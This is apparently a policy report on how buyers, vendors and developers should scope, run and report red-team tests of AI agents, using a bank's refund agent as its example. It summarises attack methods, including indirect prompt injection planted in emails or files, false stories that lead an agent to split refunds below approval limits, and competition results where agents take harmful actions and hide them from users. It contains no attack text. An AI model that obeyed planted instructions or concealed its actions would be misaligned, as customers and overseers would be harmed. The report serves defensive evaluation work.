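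Results may not hold after a system changes, so the parties should agree in advance on what triggers a retest. The Japan AI Safety Institute's triggers include new threats, changes in the outside environment or the data a system receives, new or altered security measures, further training, and a changed system prompt. Srivastava and colleagues call for retesting after any structural revision, and the OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers check that fixes have worked.

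If a vendor adjusts its prompt every week, following these triggers literally would mean commissioning a new exercise every week. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests pairing each attack with an automatic check of whether it worked, so that a program can run the whole set again. The vendor could then rerun its saved attacks after a small change instead of commissioning a new exercise, and bring back human testers for a new model, a new tool, fine-tuning or wider permissions.

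Cartagena and Teixeira varied only the instructions and found that a change that looks small can matter. The agreement should therefore also require the human testers to return if the saved attacks start to succeed more often.

### Rules of engagement

The scope statement covers what to test, and rules of engagement also cover how the testers may behave. Before they begin, cyber red teams agree these rules with the host, the organisation whose system they will attack. According to Sinha and colleagues, the rules define the scope, the assumed attackers and the legal conditions. They also set limits to prevent accidental losses, and timetables for reporting, fixing and publishing the findings.

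The host sets the desired outcomes, gives good-faith testers reasonable protection from legal action, and lets them publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. The testers follow the host's priorities, stay within the agreed bounds, and report flaws through the agreed channel. The host and testers also decide who will tell other affected companies about a flaw.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt these rules because they see AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. An AI product consists largely of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. Cyber teams have also spent decades developing procedures and tools, and extending these would be quicker and cheaper than starting again. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong when coordination is poor. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models,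 and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Opponents argue that AI differs in kind from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI. Their reply is persuasive for theft and fraud, but less so for failures without an attacker, such as an agent that misstates the refund policy to an honest customer. They partly allow for this by advising teams to consult psychologists or other specialists about social harms. They also accept that many AI flaws have no known fix, so rules borrowed from cybersecurity would need to cover flaws the host can't repair.

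Their paper makes an argument and doesn't measure whether teams with such rules find more flaws. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, caution that its practices may not transfer fully to systems that behave unpredictably. Rules of engagement are needed either way, because someone who attacks a system that can pay out money needs permission and limits.

The Japan AI Safety Institute says the parties should agree on when to stop the exercise, whom to call if something breaks, and how to report a critical flaw before the final report is ready. They should also prepare for a real attack during the test, which staff might mistake for part of the exercise. A contract with an outside testing firm should cover confidential information and can also cover liability for problems the test causes.

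At the bank, the rules might limit testers to dummy accounts and a fixed total of refunds. The vendor would also have to check the model developer's terms, because the bank's permission to attack the agent doesn't cover the developer's model.

### How a narrow scope weakened New York City's audit law

A testing requirement achieves little if companies can easily decide that it doesn't apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion without a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

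The audit only partly resembles red-teaming. It is mandatory, and it compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races, without anyone attacking the tool. But like the bank, most of the employers lease their tools from vendors, and the law places duties only on the employers.

The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists a person's decision. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one might need an audit, depending on how their recruiters weigh the scores.

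For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Even among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not say how many of the rest had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University students. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed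 notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published audits also had gaps. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios that compare groups because a group made up less than 2% of the data, which the rules allow. Most of the missing ratios concerned Indigenous groups. Of the 386 ratios in the audits, only nine were below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. In a companion study, however, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors in that study had clients who paid for an audit but did not post it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

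The State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the review, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the city had trouble identifying violations, especially when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. The Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

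The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, concludes that the law appears "scoped too narrowly" to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. Weak enforcement also contributed, but the law's definition made enforcement harder because the city could not tell from a missing audit whether the employer was required to have one.

A red-teaming rule could avoid some of this by depending on facts an outsider can check, such as whether an agent can move money. It could also require a company that considers itself exempt to explain why in writing, so that silence would no longer be ambiguous. The bank could ask its vendor for the same explanation in their contract.

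### Which systems need red-teaming?

Red-teaming every AI product would waste effort on systems that can do little harm. OWASP's GenAI Security Project advises organisations to classify their AI systems by autonomy, data sensitivity and potential impact. The OWASP AI Exchange ranks flaws in agents partly by whether the damage is reversible. These criteria could support a three-tier rule.

| Tier | What the system does | Example | Testing before use |
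|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives out public information and takes no actions; mistakes are cheap to correct | A shop's chatbot for opening hours | Ordinary accuracy checks; no separate red-team |
| Middle | Handles personal data or advises on something important, but a person takes every action | An assistant that drafts replies to complaints | Automated attacks adapted to the use, and a short session with human testers |
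| High | Takes costly or irreversible actions, or could seriously harm someone | The bank's agent | Human testers attack the whole system in the deployer's configuration, with agreed retests |

Each deployment needs its own tier because a deployer can change what a product is allowed to do. If the bank required staff to approve every refund, its agent might drop to the middle tier. But if that approval existed only on paper, this could create a loophole like New York's. A clerk who approves 300 refunds a day with one click each provides little oversight. The bank should therefore count human approval towards a lower tier only after testers have tried to get false claims past the staff.

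The obvious objection is cost. Sinha and colleagues describe red-teaming as inherently resource-intensive, and Srivastava and colleagues write that manual exercises take skilled people, extensive planning and a lot of time. A company with five employees may have no one who can attack its product competently. If customers demanded a full exercise for every sale, some small vendors might leave the market to larger ones.

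The tiers address part of the objection, since many small vendors sell products that would need little or no red-teaming. A vendor in the high tier can test the common parts of its product once and give the results to all its customers, who then test only what they have changed. It can also reduce its product's permissions. For example, a small vendor that can't afford to test an agent that issues refunds could sell a version that only drafts them for staff to approve.

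Automation is a less complete answer. Srivastava and colleagues at the technology company Infosys argue that it makes testing faster, cheaper and more consistent, but they cite evidence that human oversight remains indispensable. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that open-source tools for AI red-teaming were mostly research code, often poorly maintained and focused on the model. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* now lists a free manual with an eight-phase method, which begins with planning and scoping, according to the security company NeuralTrust. A small vendor could use the manual to plan a test but would still need someone skilled to run it.

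These replies leave some burden on a small vendor with a high-risk product. That burden is easier to justify than an exemption based on size, because leaked account details harm a customer just as much when the vendor is small.

### A scope statement for the bank's agent

The bank's agent is in the high tier because it reads account records and issues refunds on its own. A short scope statement could divide the testing as follows.

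| | Developer | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The model alone | The whole agent, with its instructions, filters and refund tool | The bank's settings, refund policy, payment limits and staff approval |
| Harms | Help with serious crime; leaks of training data | Wrongful refunds; leaked account records; false promises | Refunds outside the policy; false claims that staff approve |
| Attackers and access | Skilled strangers; testers have full access to the model | Strangers and logged-in customers; testers see everything except the model's inner workings | Customers who lie about fees; an employee who can edit the policy |
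| Budget | As stated in its published report | Two testers for ten days, plus automated attacks with single messages and long conversations | Three fraud staff for two days |
| Languages and users | As stated in its published report | English and Spanish speakers | The bank's own customers, including those who mix the two languages |
| Version | The exact model release | The same release inside a named version of the agent, in a test copy | The same version with the bank's settings and dummy accounts |
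| Left out, and why | Refunds, because the model has no refund tool | Training data, which the vendor can't see; overload attacks, which the developer's terms forbid | General misuse of the model, which the developer tests |
| Retest after | A new release or further training | A new model or tool, or fine-tuning; saved attacks rerun after any new instructions | A higher refund limit, a new source of documents or a serious fraud |

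The days and numbers of testers are only examples. A regional bank probably can't negotiate with a large developer, so the vendor would have to fill in the developer's column from published documents and write "unknown" where those documents lack the answer. The bank could then accept the gap, ask the vendor to test for it, or restrict the agent.

Each party could pass its own tests and still miss an attack that spans more than one column. For example, a customer's false story might lead the agent to split one large refund into payments too small to need staff approval. The statement should also name who will test the whole chain, from the customer's first message to the payment. Whoever pays for the work, the vendor is the natural choice because it can run a complete copy of the agent with the bank's settings. The bank's fraud staff would supply the false stories and check the test payment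 records, since the agent's replies might look correct even when the refunds are not.

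## What standards would make a red-team result usable by a buyer?

Even if the bank, its vendor and the developer agree on a scope statement, two competent teams that follow it can report very different results. One team may have better attacks, more time or a looser definition of success. A bank that receives only a percentage can't tell how much is due to the agent and how much to the testers. It needs a detailed report for that, and the published standards for such reports are still incomplete.

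### Why two teams get different results

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much red-team results depend on the choice of attacks. CAISI, a NIST centre then called the US AI Safety Institute, studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an agent reads during a legitimate task. It used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich, to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

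The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the framework's office tasks to develop new attacks for this particular model, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A vendor that ran only the existing attacks could honestly have reported 11%. The new attacks also worked in the framework's three other simulated settings, including banking.

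Repeating the attacks also raised the success rate. Across five malicious tasks, the average rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI made each attack 25 times. The average also hid large differences between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI suggests looking at results task by task. The bank would want the same, since it would learn little about wrongful refunds from an average that also included rude replies.

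Public competitions provide much larger samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts ruled on appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to show every kind of forbidden behaviour.

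Those totals give a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, but the organisers report an average of 12.7% because they counted successes per user session. Both numbers are correct, but a buyer who compared one vendor's rate per attempt with another's rate per session would be misled.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports lower success rates from a later competition on the same platform, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may explain part of the drop, but the rules had also changed. Participants had a single turn and could attack only through text planted in the material an agent read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

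Counting only the harmful actions that the agent also hid made the headline rates much lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published figures imply about 2%, four times the headline rate. A bank loses the money from a false refund whether or not the agent mentions it, so it would need the higher figures.

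The result also depended on who took part. Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-identical attacks that worked on several models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A team without that person might have judged the same agents noticeably safer.

Red-teaming competitions are better for comparing models than for measuring how safe any one model is. All the models faced the same rules, most had between 130 and 160 attackers, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends that users compare models this way when choosing one for an agent. Dziemian and colleagues warn against using the attack success rates to measure security in real use, partly because participants could see the whole conversation and knew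 which action to trigger.

Developers have since replaced many of these models. The competition now runs repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. But competitors attack agents in invented scenarios, so even a current result would not cover the bank's refund tool or the vendor's instructions.

### Who decides what counts as a success?

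The success rate also depends on the scorer, which in large tests is usually a program or a language model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of scoring the same kinds of attack on three small open models. For attacks that translated harmful requests into less widely used languages, a program that searched the answers for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A trained classifier counted 94. A language model that checked whether each answer was specific and convincing counted four (2.7%).

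When the researchers read one model's 50 selected answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it. None of the three scoring methods was always the strictest, though. For attacks based on persuasion, the language model counted 79 successes and the classifier only ten. The researchers note that disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong, and that finding out would take independent labels for individual answers.

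*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the effect of scoring errors. If the true success rate is *a*, the scorer recognises a share *t* of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of failed attacks, then the expected reported rate is

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks on the bank's agent succeed 1% of the time. A scorer that correctly flags 90% of the successes (*t*) and wrongly flags 2% of the failures (*f*) would report a success rate of about 2.9%, and most of the successes it reported would be false alarms. If the bank knows both error rates, it can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. Without them, it can't tell whether the vendor's figure is too high or too low.

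The scorer's error rates have to be measured on the product in question. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a scorer that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. One system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%, because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A vendor that uses an automated scorer should therefore have people check a sample of its own agent's answers. This is easier for refunds, since the payment records show what the agent paid and the testers know which of their stories were false.

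An attack's success rate also depends on how many answers the testers generate for each request. In one published comparison, an attack method scored 89% and a rival 31%, but the researchers generated 392 answers per request for the first method and only one for the second. Of the 392, they judged the one that looked most harmful. The requests may also be poorly chosen. Of ten requests that another team had used to test for banned political activity, *Comparison requires valid measurement* found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

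### What a clean report can show

A vendor may report that no attack succeeded. If its testers made *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success, the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker who tries *k* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that is about 9.6% for ten tries and 63% for 100.

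| Clean attempts in the test | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 10 tries at that rate | Chance in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The result is weaker still if the scorer misses some successful attacks. If it detects only 70% of them, the upper limit on the success rate after 300 attempts with no recorded success rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

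These limits assume independent attempts, but testers might reach 300 attempts by wording each of ten ideas in 30 ways. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten attempts, and the upper limit is about 26%. A report should therefore say how many distinct attacks the testers tried as well as how many messages they sent.

The formula for repeated tries can also overestimate the danger. If every attack in CAISI's experiment had carried a 57% chance of success on each try, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 tries. The average success rate reached only 80%, presumably because some attacks seldom or never worked. An average can't show whether an agent has a small weakness everywhere or a large one in a few places.

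Adaptive attackers cause the opposite error. They learn from each failure and reuse whatever works, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. In the later Gray Swan competition, successes against several models sped up after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective strategies and reused them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they came from, at least half worked again. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate averages all participants' attempts, so someone who already has a working attack may be about 100 times more likely to succeed than that average suggests.

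A criminal may also develop the working attack on a different product. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A criminal could therefore practise on another company's agent for weeks and then need only a few tries against the bank's.

For these reasons, a clean report is weak evidence that an agent is safe. It shows that one team failed to break the agent with the methods and effort it used, which is useful to know if the team was skilled and had plenty of time. But the statistical limit applies only to attacks like those the team tried. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

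A successful attack is stronger evidence than the absence of one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls the search for such examples an "existence proof" and exempts it from most of the paper's criticism. A buyer may therefore learn more from a report with five well-described failures than from one with none.

### What the report should contain

The scope statement records only what the parties planned to test, so the report has to describe what the testers did, in enough detail for another team to understand why its own result might differ. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

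| Item | What to state | Example for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | The exact release of each component; the instructions, tools, permissions and filters in place | Agent release 4.2 on a named model release; refunds up to $20 without approval; filters on |
| Access | What testers could see and control | The agent's instructions and logs, but not the model's inner workings; dummy customer accounts |
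| Effort | People, time, attempts, tries per attack, and whether testers could adapt | Two testers for ten days; 2,400 conversations based on 60 distinct attacks; 25 tries for each promising attack |
| Attack types | The share of stock and new attacks, with separate results for each type and harm | 40 stock and 20 new attacks; refunds and leaked records reported separately |
| Scoring rules and error rate | What counts as a success, who decides, and how often they are wrong | Any payment outside the policy, according to payment records; for leaks, a language model that people checked on 200 answers |
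| Failures found | The number, severity and conditions of all failures, including those the vendor disputes | Four ways to obtain a false refund, one of which worked in 18 of 25 tries |
| Fixes and retests | What changed, who retested it and how, and what remains open | Three fixed and retested with new wording; one open, with refunds limited meanwhile |

A success rate is hard to interpret without effort, though vendors may be tempted to leave effort out because it can make a good result look less impressive. The 2025 competition added OpenAI's o3 model late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its success rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every attack the same number of responses in tests that are being compared, and reporting the cumulative failure rate over repeated tries. A useful report for the bank would give the share of attacks that produced a refund on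 the first try and the share that did so at least once in 25 tries.

The attack types should also suit the product. Srivastava and colleagues propose separate success rates for attacks that are relevant to the application's business and attacks that aren't. Otherwise, a vendor could make its average look better by adding hundreds of irrelevant requests that the agent easily declines.

The report also needs to explain what "fixed" means, because a vendor might block the exact message the testers used and leave the underlying weakness in place. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating each AI flaw with no known fix as a class of vulnerability, with particular attacks listed separately under it. Testers could then report that the vendor had blocked three attacks but the class remained open. The bank would know to keep a limit on refunds even after a successful retest.

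CAISI's experiment shows why a retest needs new attacks. CAISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. A retest with only those attacks would have shown the real improvement but not the 81% success rate of the new attacks.

### Which standards already exist

The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out what AI developers should disclose when they use benchmarks to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 does not cover red-teaming, and it concerns the quality of the report rather than the quality of the test.

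Many of its criteria would still suit a red-team report. A developer should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If a model graded the results, the developer should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. The developer should also say what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether it decided this in advance. A vendor could apply this to the bank's agent by stating before the test how many wrongful refunds would delay the release.

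*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The unmet criteria included providing sample questions and a full account of how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before it existed, so the gaps don't show that they ignored it.

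In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. The organisation that created the test later required models to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models. OpenAI said which version it had used, but not how this might affect the result.

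An international standard would be the easiest kind for a contract to cite. ISO and IEC, which published ISO/IEC 42001, are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Of the four parts discussed here, they have published only Part 2, an overview, which came out in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* includes standardised test records for audits among its uses. Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached a final draft when ISO/IEC (2026) listed it.

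Part 7 covers red-teaming, and its planned scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings. ISO/IEC registered it as a project on 15 April 2025, and the catalogues still list it at that early stage. Part 8 covers assessing the quality of generative AI systems, including by red-teaming. Singapore announced it in April 2026, and Indiplomacy (2026) described its aim as more consistent, reliable and comparable results. A working group has prepared a draft, but ISO/IEC lists the part as under development. It applies to systems that turn text prompts into text, so it may suit a chatbot better than an agent that moves money.

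Buyers can already use AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard combines an audit of the vendor's controls with regular outside testing, including for adversarial attacks and unsafe tool calls. The testing makes it more relevant to the bank than a certificate based only on procedures. An insurer has a reason to find weaknesses before they lead to claims, although a certification business also gains from certifying more customers. The bank should also ask for the test report, because the certificate alone would not show how many attacks were attempted or which failures were found.

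Other documents address related problems. OWASP's criteria help a buyer or vendor choose a red-team provider before the test. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before release, and the organisation operating a system is expected to test it again before deployment, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard strictly. NIST's draft AI 200-2 doesn't set a common test.

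| Document | Status on 6 December 2026 | Use for a buyer of the bank's kind |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2, overview of testing | Published November 2025 | General test records |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, verification and validation | Final draft in 2026 | Methods other than red-teaming |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red-teaming | In development | Would cover reporting; no final text to cite |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, generative AI quality | In development | Would support comparison of text systems |
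| STREAM version 1 | Published August 2025 | A checklist to adapt; excludes red-teaming |
| AIUC-1 | In use | Certification with outside tests of agents |
| OWASP provider criteria | Published | Help in choosing a testing firm |

Until Part 7 is ready, the bank could put its own list in the contract, based on the items above and the relevant STREAM criteria. But every large customer may then ask the vendor for a slightly different report. Industry groups could avoid this by agreeing on one form for their members.

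Vendors can report results in a standard form without all facing the same attacks. If every vendor ran the same fixed set, buyers could compare the results, but vendors could also train their products to resist that set and little else. Dziemian and colleagues argue that fixed security benchmarks go out of date quickly because attackers and defenders both keep changing their methods. Vendors should instead report two results, one from a shared set for comparison and one from testers free to invent attacks for the product. If the agent does much worse against the invented attacks, the bank should give the shared-set result little weight.

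### Is red-teaming still "security theater"?

In 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether red-teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", a show of protection with little behind it. They compared public exercises and reviewed the research literature, and found little agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it, how long it should take or what to disclose afterwards. They thought it could be valuable but objected to presenting it as the answer to every AI risk. They also wrote a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

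Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on an October workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI testing with penetration testing, in which people are hired to break into computer systems. Penetration testers have a standard procedure and rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. Carlini described his own process for AI flaws as "write research paper, upload to arXiv". He was unsure whom to tell when a flaw in a developer's model also affected every company using it.

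Companies that want to run and report a serious test have much more to work from than they did in early 2024, which answers part of the criticism. The Japanese and OWASP guides explain how to plan an exercise, STREAM shows what detailed disclosure could look like, and the competition organisers publish their rules, denominators and limitations.

Other parts remain valid. A 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, including Feffer, found that AI red-teaming still lacked formal procedures, realistic imitation of attackers, responsible disclosure and mature tools. Nguyen and colleagues published their comparison of scoring methods as recently as October 2026, so the meaning of "success" is not settled. People may never fully agree on what counts as harm for what Feffer and colleagues called "dissentive risks", such as stereotyping, though a wrongful refund is easier to define. The international standard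 on red-teaming is also unfinished.

### One report for many buyers

The bank already relies on attestation reports for other software. Under SOC 2, a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, accounting firms report on a software company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. The company gives the same report to all its customers, usually in confidence, so it doesn't have to host hundreds of separate audits.

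A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. It describes the system, the examiner's tests and any exceptions, such as a former employee who could still log in a week after leaving. It also lists controls that each customer must run itself, because the company's controls depend on them. If the company relies on a supplier such as a cloud provider, the report says whether the examination included that supplier.

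A shared red-team report could copy much of this. The vendor's report would list the versions and dates covered, describe every failure, and specify whether the testers had examined the developer's model or only the agent. The section on customer controls would be especially useful. It might state that the results assume a refund limit of $20, staff approval above that amount, and a policy document that only two employees can edit. A bank with a limit of $200 would then know that part of the result didn't apply to it and could test that part itself.

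The analogy is weaker for sampling. An accountant checking whether managers approved new user accounts can draw 25 cases at random from the year's list and reasonably conclude from them whether the control worked that year. A red-teamer can't sample this way, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks and an attacker won't choose one at random. The red-teamer can therefore report only which of the attempted attacks failed.

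Customers read a Type 2 report about last year because well-run controls tend to keep working, but a red-team result loses value even if the product stays the same, because attackers keep developing new methods. A shared red-team report would therefore need an expiry date as well as the agreed triggers for a retest.

SOC 2 examiners also work from common criteria. No equivalent list exists for attacks on AI agents, so an examiner could not responsibly sign an opinion that an agent was secure. The examiner could confirm narrower facts, such as whether the testers had the access described, the count of attempts was correct, the vendor had left all failures in the results and the retests took place. The bank would still have to judge whether the test was good enough for its purposes.

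Exceptions are harder to share as well. Customers can read about the former employee's account without learning how to break in, but a full description of a successful attack shows readers how to repeat it. If the vendor sent it to 200 banks, it could easily leak, and the attack might work on other companies' agents. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and shared the full data only with the British and American government institutes. They publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones.

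The vendor could similarly tell every customer what each failure allowed an attacker to do, how often the attack worked and whether the vendor had fixed the problem, while only the vendor and the developer received the exact wording of the attack. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer that leaves sensitive details out of a report show them to an independent body and include that body's statement. With such a statement, the bank would know that someone outside the vendor had seen the evidence, even though the bank could not repeat the attack itself.

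## Who should do the testing, and with what access and independence?

A buyer has to consider both how much access the testers had and whose interests they served. The vendor's report will name who tested the agent, which might be the vendor's own engineers, a security firm it hired, or a researcher it has never paid. The people who know a product best usually work for the vendor, while those most free to criticise it often have only a customer's access.

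### Five possible testers

For the bank's agent, the candidates compare roughly as follows.

| Tester | Knows best | Can reach | Incentive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The model and its earlier failures | The model's internals and training data | To find flaws before release, but also to release | Spread over all the developer's customers |
| Vendor's contractor | Methods of attack | Whatever the vendor opens up | To win the vendor's next contract | A fee for each exercise |
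| Bank's own team | The refund policy, the customers and past fraud | The bank's settings and records; the agent from the outside | To avoid losses, but perhaps also to launch on time | Staff time, and training in how to attack an AI system |
| Independent examiner | Methods of attack, and how other products fared | Public access, unless the vendor agrees to more | A reputation for accuracy, and sometimes for dramatic findings | Grants, a shared fund or a buyer's fee |
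| Government body | Threats known to the security services | What a law or an agreement allows | Public safety and the government's priorities | Public money, with staff for only a few systems |

The bank has mixed incentives. It has good reason to test the refund tool thoroughly because it loses money on every false refund. But the manager who chose the agent may not welcome bad news two weeks before the launch. Some failures also harm customers more than the bank. If the agent leaks an account record, the customer has to deal with the consequences, and the bank may pay for only part of the damage. The bank could reduce these conflicts by having its fraud or audit staff run the test instead of the project team.

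Independence doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Researchers get more attention for finding a spectacular flaw than for reporting that a product held up well. Government testers may be technically excellent, but they answer to politicians and could not examine every business product on the market.

Bogen sorts assessments into three degrees of independence and finds a use for each. Assessors with low independence, such as a company's own staff, have privileged access that helps them map risks thoroughly, and they leave a paper trail for others to check. At medium independence, a credible outsider with little stake in the result verifies a company's claims, which gives other people some confidence in them. Highly independent assessors choose their own questions and describe their findings as they see fit, and they are the most likely to expose a risk the company would prefer to ignore.

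The developer's own team ranks low on this scale, and a contractor ranks medium at best. If the vendor sets the contractor's scope and edits the report, the test is closer to self-assessment, regardless of who is named as the report's author. The scale doesn't measure usefulness, though. Bogen points out that a narrow test with very little independence can still produce findings that a company acts on.

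### What outside testing is for

Outside testers may do quite different jobs, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. This is the most detailed account, and it comes from the developers' side. The Forum is an industry body, and the paper describes practices among its member companies.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests. They can rerun a test, review its design, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a release decision. Each method misses some problems. A design review may show that a test measures general knowledge of biology instead of the ability to make a weapon, but it won't reveal a programming error in the test. Rerunning the test may expose that error, but testers need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which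 they often can't get. Even with both, the model's answers vary from run to run.

In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, and the Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating safety claims.

The vendor could describe several kinds of work as "external testing". If it hired a fraud specialist for a week to help its own team, that would be supplementation, and nobody outside the company would have checked the result. If a firm reran a sample of the vendor's 1,000 attempts, it would be confirming the 0.2% figure. Neither would show how the agent copes with attacks the vendor never thought of. The bank needs a robustness assessment for that.

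In the Forum's account, member developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful, and the assessments complement internal work without replacing it. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but the drawback for a buyer is that a company can decline an outside check even if it is the one most likely to need it.

### What each level of access allows

A tester's conclusions can go no further than the evidence the tester could reach.

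| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The same chat window as a customer | A customer can obtain a false refund in this way | Why the attack worked, and whether the model or a filter stopped the others |
| Inside the product | Instructions, logs and tool commands; the ability to switch filters off | Which component failed, and how often only one safeguard prevented a loss | Whether the vendor knew of the flaw, or found others |
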